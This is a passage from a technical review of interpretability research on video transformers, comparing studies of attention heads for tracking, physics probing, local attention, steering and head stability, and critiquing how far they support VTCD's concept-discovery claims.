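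In *Denoise to Track*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a tracker, HeFT, that uses a single attention head, because the best head in a layer almost always tracked better than the whole layer. They describe three kinds of head: some match the same point across frames, some match anything with a similar meaning, and some attend to nearby positions. These roles stayed the same from video to video, which supports VTCD's choice to analyse heads separately. But a head that matches by meaning would cover both a target and its look-alikes, so a concept found in such a head may not track a single object.

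With the video model Cosmos-Predict2, HeFT reached 63.5% on the same accuracy measure on DAVIS, and 54.9% without selecting a head. Yuan and colleagues chose the head using results on DAVIS, which probably inflated the 63.5%. They kept the same head for two other benchmarks, where HeFT reached 54.5% and 53.5%, compared with 40.2% and 39.7% for DiffTrack on the same model. HeFT also has other improvements, such as sharper feature maps, so the head doesn't account for the whole difference.

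Yuan and colleagues also tested how position information affects tracking. These models encode a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its query and key. Some pairs rotate quickly as the position changes, which makes them sensitive to small shifts, while others rotate slowly and barely change. Tracking improved without the fastest 15% of pairs, and using only the slowest 45% worked about as well as using the full set. The best head for tracking therefore seems to match points mainly by content and only slightly by position, which works well when every object looks different.

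The two studies report different results for keys, the features that VTCD clusters by default. Nam and colleagues found that comparing queries with keys was more accurate than comparing keys with keys. In HeFT, comparing keys with keys did slightly better, at 63.5% against 62.7%. Keys alone evidently contain much of the information a tracker needs, at least in some models.

### Identical objects and hidden objects

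To test for identity, a video has to make appearance and position give the wrong answer. Two identical balls rolling past each other will do. Suppose ball A starts on the left and ball B on the right, and each moves two steps per frame:

| Frame | Ball A | Ball B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 |

In frame 3, B is the ball nearest to A's last position, one step away, so a tracker that picks the nearest look-alike mistakes B for A. A tracker that also uses A's speed predicts that A will be at position 6 and identifies it correctly. The same three frames would also fit two balls that collided and bounced back, so a fair test needs frames close enough together to show what happened in between.

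Such cases are hard for purpose-built trackers. *The generator is the tracker* (2026) describes results on DanceTrack, a dataset of dancers in matching costumes. Strong systems score about 70 to 80 for finding the dancers in each frame, but only about 30 for keeping track of which dancer is which. An overlap score like the one on DAVIS'16 is closer to a measure of finding objects than of keeping track of which is which.

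In the shell game, the ball is also hidden, under one of several identical cups that someone shuffles. Van Hoorick and colleagues tested TCOW on 14 real videos of cup games, and its predictions overlapped the correct container by only 7.6%. They note that shuffled cups are very hard for it, especially identical ones. TCOW's tracking concepts therefore don't reliably track one cup among several.

Much larger models had the same trouble in 2026. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) introduced VET-Bench, a set of synthetic videos of identical objects that can be told apart only by their continuous motion. *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that answer directly stay near chance. Ye and colleagues argue that this is because each swap has to build on the result of the one before, and a network with a fixed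 number of layers can chain only so many steps. They changed a model so that each layer's output for earlier frames feeds into its processing of later ones. The changed model reached 100% on VET-Bench, and 99% on games of 50 swaps after training on at most 30. VTCD's four models also have a fixed depth. They might still track objects through a single crossing in a short clip, but that would need a demonstration.

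Hiding an object is a weaker test if the object looks unlike everything else, because a tracker can recognise it when it comes back. Even so, video training helps less than one might expect. *Probing and Leveraging Video Diffusion Transformer Features for Robust Point Tracking* (Son, An and colleagues, 2025) compared features from many models at the same resolution, without training a tracker on them. The table gives the average accuracy for three of the models on DAVIS and on a harder dataset, where it separates points that never disappear and return from points that often do.

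| Model | Training | DAVIS | Points that never reappear | Points that often reappear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CogVideoX-5B | Generating video | 49.7% | 47.5% | 25.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Predicting hidden parts of video | 40.1% | 31.4% | 18.8% |
| DINOv3-7B | Images only | 42.6% | 28.0% | 23.6% |

CogVideoX-5B outscores the image model by almost 20 points when the tracked points stay in view, but by only 1.4 when they keep vanishing. V-JEPA 2, the model in the comparison most closely related to VideoMAE, scores below the image model on DAVIS and on the tracked points that often reappear. The method matches every frame directly with the first one, so it tests the features rather than any memory the model might have.

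In *Point Prompting*, Shrivastava, Mehta and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the model's own computation. They painted a coloured dot on an object in the first frame and had a video diffusion model regenerate the rest. The dot moved with the object, and the tracks persisted when something hid the object. Nobody passes a mask from frame to frame, so the model itself has to restore the dot when the object reappears. It could still do this by recognising the object rather than tracking it, so the experiment would be more telling with two identical objects and a dot on only one.

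TCOW allows a similar test of VTCD's concepts because it takes the target's mask as an input. A researcher could use Kubric to render a video of two identical balls that pass or bounce off each other behind a screen, then run TCOW on it twice, marking a different ball each time. A concept that represents the target should cover the marked ball in each run and stay with it after it emerges from behind the screen. A concept that covers both balls in both runs represents their appearance.

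The other three models have no such input. For them, a researcher could train a small classifier to tell which ball started on the left from each ball's features in the last frames, then test it on new videos. If the balls passed each other as often as they bounced, neither their appearance nor their final position would reveal the answer. If the classifier succeeded, the model's features would at least contain the information, and changing that information inside the network would show whether the output depends on it.

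## Do attention heads for grouping and grounding recur across models?

VTCD searches each attention head separately, so its findings about what models share are partly findings about what heads do. Kowal and colleagues describe TCOW as working in stages, in which early heads group tokens by position and later layers build on these groups. In TCOW's layer 5, head 1 has a concept for position, while head 6 has one for falling objects.

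Several studies from 2026 tested heads in other video models by measuring where they attend or by switching them off. Attention to nearby tokens matters in more than one model, and simple patterns, such as attending to the next frame, recur when researchers train the same model again. But the heads that follow these patterns mostly change from run to run. None of these studies shows that a head in one model does the same job as a head in another.

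### What a cluster of keys leaves open

A cluster of keys groups tokens that a head treats alike as sources of information, but it doesn't show which tokens receive that information.

Suppose two heads both give a ball's token the key (1, 0) and a table's token the key (0, 1). A hand's token has the query (3, 0) in the first head and (0, 3) in the second. Ignoring the scaling by key dimension, the first head puts exp(3) / (exp(3) + 1) = 95% of the hand's attention on the ball, and the second puts 95% on the table. Because the keys match, VTCD would find the same clusters in both heads and produce the same masks. The values could also differ, with one head passing on the ball's colour and the other its speed.

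Head 6, which contains the "falling objects" concept, might collect information from falling objects or give them little attention. To find out which, researchers have to measure the head's attention directly, or block it and check what changes.

### A shift a third of the way through

Joseph and colleagues studied V-JEPA 2, a self-supervised model that predicts the features of hidden parts of a video instead of their pixels, and VideoMAE-v2, the successor to VideoMAE. They first looked for the depth at which information about physics becomes readable. At every layer, they trained a linear classifier to separate physically possible videos from impossible ones, such as those where an object vanishes or a cube turns into a cone.

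In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, to between 85% and 95% roughly a third of the way through the network. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar shift. Accuracy at detecting shuffled frames also jumped, but accuracy at counting objects and classifying Something-Something-v2 actions did not, so the jump isn't a general effect of depth.

In synthetic videos of a single rolling ball, the ball's speed was readable from the earliest layers, but its direction became reliably readable only at the shift, between layers 7 and 8 of 24 in V-JEPA 2 Large. After the shift, individual tokens in many parts of the frame encoded the ball's direction, and a classifier trained on one half of the frame began to work on the other half. If VTCD's models do the same, a support mask that covers only the ball misses some of the places where the network stores information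 about the ball's motion.

At the same depth, some heads began to attend mostly to tokens close by in space and time, alongside others with a longer range. To test whether this local attention matters, Joseph and colleagues set the attention weights between nearby tokens to zero in these layers and scaled up the rest:

w′_ij = w_ij · 1[d_ij > r] / Σ_m w_im · 1[d_im > r]

Here d_ij is the distance between tokens *i* and *j*, in space or in time, and r is the range of the mask. They then measured how well classifiers could still read three things from the features:

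| Attention removed | Direction of motion (R²) | Possible or impossible | ImageNet classification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Up to 3 patches away | 0.95 | 67.2% | 33.3% |
| Up to 7 patches away | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Up to 1 time step away | 0.94 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Up to 3 time steps away | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Combined: 3 patches, 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

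This is stronger causal evidence than VTCD provides for any of its matched concepts. The masks severely impaired performance on physics and motion tasks but had little effect on still-image classification, so they hadn't disabled the network as a whole.

Masking attention across both space and time destroyed the direction signal, but masking either alone hardly affected it. Either kind of attention is apparently enough to preserve the signal here.

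Direction and physical plausibility may depend on different parts of the attention in these layers, although Joseph and colleagues conclude that they share a mechanism, local attention. In the table, removing three time steps left plausibility near chance but direction at 0.83, while the combined mask lowered direction to 0.14 but left plausibility at 61.7%.

The longest of these masks is also not very local. A clip has eight time steps, and this mask covers a token's own step and three on either side, which removes 44 of the 64 possible pairs of steps. The study doesn't compare the masks with removing the same amount of long-range attention, or with masking other layers. Because the masks are defined by distance, they test short-range attention in general more than any particular head.

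The suppression test covers only V-JEPA 2. VideoMAE-v2 has a similar shift at a similar depth, but it is unknown whether that shift depends on local attention.

### Direction and plausibility in separate subspaces

The physics engine in a video game computes an object's velocity once, stores it and reuses it whenever something depends on the object's motion. If V-JEPA 2 worked this way, the classifier that detects impossible videos should use the same part of the features as the one that reads direction.

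Joseph and colleagues tested this by collecting the weight vectors of many classifiers for each task and comparing the subspaces they span. The share of subspace B that lies within subspace A is

overlap = ‖ Q_Aᵀ Q_B ‖² / dim(B)

The columns of Q_A and Q_B are perpendicular unit vectors that span their respective subspaces. At layer 8 of V-JEPA 2 Large, the direction subspace, with 136 of the 1,024 dimensions, contained 12.9% of the plausibility subspace. A random subspace of that size would contain 13.3% (136/1,024), so the two overlapped no more than chance would produce. The average angle between them was 69 degrees, which is close to perpendicular.

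This counts against a single motion variable that both tasks read from the same place, but it doesn't rule out every kind of reuse. A layer could compute plausibility from direction and write the result into a different part of the features, so the two representations would be perpendicular even though one depends on the other. Some violations also don't involve direction, since a network can detect a cube turning into a cone without detecting which way it moves.

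Direction also takes up many dimensions. Joseph and colleagues tried to change the direction encoded at layer 8 to a chosen angle, then measured the result with a separate classifier trained on other videos. Before the change, the measured direction was 82.9 degrees from the target on average. Changing the features along the weights of 20 classifiers reduced the error to 11.9 degrees, but using five or fewer left it above 50 degrees. VTCD represents a concept by one centre in one head's keys, which is a poor fit for a quantity spread across many dimensions.

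The smaller VideoMAE-v2 models showed no reliable shift, which weakens any claim that the shift is universal. Joseph and colleagues suggest that the models' size, training data or training objective may be responsible. Size alone probably doesn't explain it, because even the Large version of V-JEPA 2, with about 300 million parameters, shows the shift. VTCD's two VideoMAE models are older and even smaller, so they may well lack it.

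### Local heads in four models

*Beyond Head Importance* (Yang, Liu and Nie, 2026) comes closest to repeating one head experiment across several video models. Yang and colleagues used V-JEPA, V-JEPA 2, VideoMAE and VideoMAE V2, each with 24 layers and 384 heads. In each of 3,000 trials, they switched off a random quarter of the heads by replacing each head's output with its average, trained a new linear classifier on the model's output, and measured how much accuracy fell. A head's importance was the average fall over the trials in which it was switched off. CRIS is similar but replaces the outputs with zero.

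They ranked the heads by importance for recognising ten actions, then removed the top quarter and tested accuracy on other tasks. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. Its last column compares the removed heads with the top quarter for objects, which was computed separately. Chance would give an overlap of 24 heads.

| Model | Actions | Objects | Left or right motion | Heads in both top quarters |
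| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V-JEPA | −34.3 | −30.6 | −31.1 | 57 |
| V-JEPA 2 | −27.9 | −26.6 | −20.7 | 51 |
| VideoMAE | −25.7 | −51.6 | −10.0 | 46 |
| VideoMAE V2 | −23.9 | −11.1 | −8.9 | 34 |

All four models have heads that several tasks depend on, though this is much less clear in VideoMAE V2. The study doesn't match heads between models, so the important heads in V-JEPA and VideoMAE could be doing different things.

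The more detailed results come from V-JEPA, where removing the quarter of heads with the shortest spatial range lowered performance on actions by 43.6 points. Removing the quarter ranked highest for importance lowered it by 34.3 points. Many local heads had unremarkable individual scores, so ranking heads individually misses their importance as a group. VTCD's head rankings could have the same limitation.

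Yang and colleagues then tested whether the local heads need to respond to the video's content. They replaced each head's attention with a fixed pattern, in which the weight between two tokens depends only on how far apart they are in each direction. The values still came from the current video. This recovered 56% of the loss for the spatially local heads and 75% for the heads with the shortest range in time, but only 27% for the top-ranked heads.

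Much of what the local heads contribute therefore comes from gathering information from the same relative positions in every clip, as a convolutional network does. This shows that grouping by position has a function, at least in V-JEPA, which offers some support for the first stage of the account of TCOW. It also means that this stage is a rather basic thing for models to share. For the spatially local heads, about 19 of the 43.6 points remained lost, which suggests that part of their contribution depends on the content of the video.

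Short-range heads can also have long-range effects, because a token can pass information to its neighbour in one layer and the neighbour can pass it further in the next. In V-JEPA, a small change to the central token had a stronger effect on the edge of the frame in the deep layers when only the more local half of the heads was active than when only the less local half was.

Removing local heads from the other three models hurt performance comparatively badly on some tasks but not all. Together with the suppression test on V-JEPA 2, this is reasonable evidence that local attention matters in several video transformers, but the evidence that it does the same thing in each is much weaker.

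### Different tests rank the models differently

Comparisons of what models encode can also depend on how researchers read it out. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) compared V-JEPA and VideoMAE models with LTX-Video, a diffusion model that generates video. They trained several kinds of classifier on the models' frozen features, including a linear one that used the average of all tokens. The most powerful classifier had its own attention layers and could compare tokens over time.

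They used two benchmarks. A scene in IntPhys2 has two possible and two impossible clips, and counts as correct only if both possible clips score higher than both impossible ones. Random scores would achieve this one time in six. MVP consists of pairs of similar videos with opposite answers, and both answers must be right, so guessing gives 25%. These are the results for the best layer of each model:

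| Model | IntPhys2, linear | IntPhys2, attention | MVP, linear | MVP, attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V-JEPA | 48.4% | 64.7% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| VideoMAE | 31.4% | 73.9% | 35.8% | 91.9% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 51.0% | 58.8% | 36.0% | 89.9% |
| LTX-Video | 49.7% | 48.4% | 50.2% | 83.0% |

VideoMAE ranks last on IntPhys2 with the linear classifier and first with the attention-based one. On MVP, the same change of classifier moves LTX-Video from first to last. So whether two models appear to encode physics equally well depends more on the benchmark and classifier than on how the models were trained. The IntPhys2 test set has only 51 scenes, and VideoMAE leads V-JEPA by about five. When Punzo and colleagues compared V-JEPA and VideoMAE models of equal size, most of the differences were not statistically significant.

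A powerful classifier might learn much of the task itself. As a check, Punzo and colleagues retrained the classifier with random labels, and V-JEPA's score on MVP fell from 95% to 10%. This shows that the classifier can't succeed without a real connection between features and labels, but not how much of that connection the video model learned. An untrained video model would be a better control for measuring what training contributed.

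Shuffling the frames lowered scores on MVP in every case, by between 8 and 49 points. On IntPhys2, V-JEPA 2.1's scores didn't change with two of the three classifiers, so a model can do well on a physics benchmark using features that ignore the order of events.

The depth results agree only loosely with the shift in V-JEPA 2. Physics was hardest to decode a quarter of the way through the networks and generally easiest between the middle and the end. The study tested only four depths per model, so it can't confirm or rule out a jump a third of the way through.

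### Steering VideoMAE with a concept vector

In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) tried changing the information inside a model instead of only reading it out. The model was the base-sized VideoMAE, which is close to the self-supervised model in VTCD. Alam trained a linear classifier on layer 5 to detect impossible videos, scaled its weight vector to length one, and added α times the scaled vector to every token. The classifier then labelled all 72 test videos impossible at α = 5 and possible at α = −5.

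Alam concludes that physical reasoning in VideoMAE can be steered directly. But the classifier that measured the effect was the one that supplied the vector. If f is the average token at layer 5 and b is the classifier's offset, its score after the change is

w · (f + αv) + b = (w · f + b) + α‖w‖

The second term grows with α regardless of what the video contains or how the model uses its features, so a large enough α will flip the label even if w has nothing to do with physics.

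The evidence that the physics representation is located at layer 5 and earlier has a similar problem, because the measurement was always at layer 5, which changes to later layers can't affect. Alam bases the claim on the finding that adding the vector at layers 0 to 5 changed the classifier's labels, while adding it at layers 6 to 11 did not.

Classifier accuracy doesn't show a shift either. It was 69.8% at layer 0 and 70.1% at layer 5, a difference well within the variation between repetitions. This is more consistent with the finding that smaller VideoMAE-v2 models lack a reliable shift than with the idea that physics emerges at layer 5.

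A fairer test would add the vector at layer 5, measure the effect at the last layer with a classifier trained there, and compare it with the effect of a random vector of the same length. Measuring the effect on VideoMAE's own output would be even more informative. If the vector represents impossibility, adding it should change how the model fills in hidden pixels, for instance by making it leave out a ball that should reappear. The experiment that steered direction in V-JEPA 2 avoided the first problem by using a separate classifier, but it also measured only the features at the steered layer, not how the model uses them later.

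### Nine runs of one architecture

If attention heads have fixed roles, the same roles should reappear when the same architecture is trained again. Ha, Anik and colleagues (2026) trained the video generator Open-Sora from scratch nine times, with three random seeds at each of three sizes (*Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*). Open-Sora has separate heads for attention within a frame and attention between frames, so the between-frame heads are easy to follow through training.

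They measured how strongly each of these heads concentrates on particular frames:

C = 1 − average of H(p) / log 16, where H(p) = −Σ p_i log p_i

Here p_i is the share of attention that goes to frame *i* of 16. C is 0 for a head that spreads its attention evenly over all frames, 0.75 for one that divides it equally between two frames, and 1 for one that attends to a single frame.

Only a small minority of heads, usually 4% to 13%, became clearly more concentrated during training. In one run of the medium-sized model, the average concentration of 16 of the 448 heads rose from 0.26 to 0.49, while the average over all heads fell from 0.25 to 0.11.

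Two runs of this model had 16 and 23 such heads, and five of them were in the same place in both runs, compared with 0.8 expected by chance. But all five were in the first block. Each run had eight concentrated heads among that block's 16 heads, so chance would put about four of them in the same place. These heads therefore recur in the same block, but there is no sign that training gives a particular head the same role each time.

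The patterns of attention recurred more reliably. Ha and colleagues examined 34 of the concentrated heads from the two runs. By the end of training, 20 attended mostly to their own frame and 13 to neighbouring frames, and both patterns appeared in both runs. One head in the first block attended mainly to the next frame in one run and to the previous frame in the other. The position of TCOW's head for falling objects (layer 5, head 6) is likewise probably specific to one training run, even if another run would also produce such a head.

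VTCD's search avoids this problem because it compares concepts from any head with concepts from any other. The problem does suggest a baseline that the search lacks, which is to compare two copies of TCOW trained from different seeds. This would show how many matches to expect when only the seed differs. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) studies the same question in language models by comparing heads' attention scores between tokens. These scores have the same meaning in every run, so the same comparison would work for video models that share a token grid.

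Attention patterns are also better evidence of learning than clusters of keys, because keys could form clusters even in an untrained network. The highest concentration of attention in the first block was about 0.01 before training and 0.42 after 1,000 steps.

It is unclear whether the concentrated heads matter for the generated videos. Ha and colleagues switched off ten of them, and the results did not differ significantly from those of the intact model or from those with random heads switched off. Their main measure was warp error, which is how poorly consecutive frames match after correcting for movement. Warp error closely tracked the amount of movement, so an intervention that made a video more static would look like an improvement. The test therefore can't show whether the heads help keep objects consistent.

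### Heads that link a question to a moment

Multimodal language models that answer questions about videos also seem to contain specialised heads. In these models, a vision encoder turns the frames into tokens, and a language model processes them together with the tokens of the question. Du, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Know When Before Speaking*, looked for heads that help with temporal grounding, the task of giving the start and end time of a described event.

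Du and colleagues tested one head of the language model at a time. They blocked its attention from the question's tokens to the video's tokens and left everything else in place, including its attention among the video tokens. A head's score was how much this reduced the overlap between the predicted and true time intervals. In all six models, a few heads had high scores and most scored near zero. They called the five highest-scoring heads in each model its "temporal grounding heads".

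To check the selection, they used the heads' attention to find the relevant part of a video, cropped the video to it when the first answer seemed unreliable, and asked again. For the model Qwen3-VL-8B, the average overlap was:

| Heads used to choose the crop | Overlap with the true interval |
| --- | --- |
| No second attempt | 59.4% |
| All heads | 57.5% |
| Five random heads | 58.3% |
| Heads ranked sixth to tenth | 60.6% |
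| Top five heads | 61.9% |

The top five heads clearly carry information that most heads don't, and there is some evidence that the final answer depends on this kind of attention. When Du and colleagues shifted these heads' attention towards the chosen interval while the model generated its answer, without any cropping, the overlap rose to 60.9%. More than five heads may be involved, because blocking heads one at a time can miss those that compensate for each other.

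Every model tested has a small set of grounding heads. Two of the five in Qwen3-VL-8B, head 11 of layer 15 and head 31 of layer 21, are also among the five in Molmo2-8B. Each model has about a thousand heads, so this overlap is very unlikely to be chance. Both models were probably built on the same language model, Qwen3-8B, and inherited its heads. MiMo-VL-7B, which has a different language model, shares none of its five with either. A common origin may also explain similarities between the two VideoMAEs in VTCD.

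Researchers don't agree on what makes a head temporal. *CircuitProbe* (2025) selects heads that give the video a substantial share of their attention and spread it over several frames. A head that attends mainly to one short moment could be essential for temporal grounding but wouldn't meet this definition.

Even well-established grounding heads would not confirm VTCD's account of grouping, because a grounding head selects a moment that fits some words, and it can do so whether or not the video tokens on an object form a group. Suppose someone asks about the clip of the falling ball, first "When does the hand let go?" and then "When does the ball disappear?" The head's attention should move from one moment to the other, but the video tokens stay the same because they come before the question and can't receive information from it.

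The models in VTCD process video without a question to answer, so any grouping by their heads has to come from attention among the video tokens. *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions* (2025) blocks attention from the text to the video, between frames, and within a frame, one kind at a time. The last two kinds are closer to what VTCD describes, but the study blocks them in the language model, after the vision encoder has already mixed the tokens. A test of grouping would have to block them inside the encoder, one set of heads at a time, and check whether the model still groups an object's tokens together.
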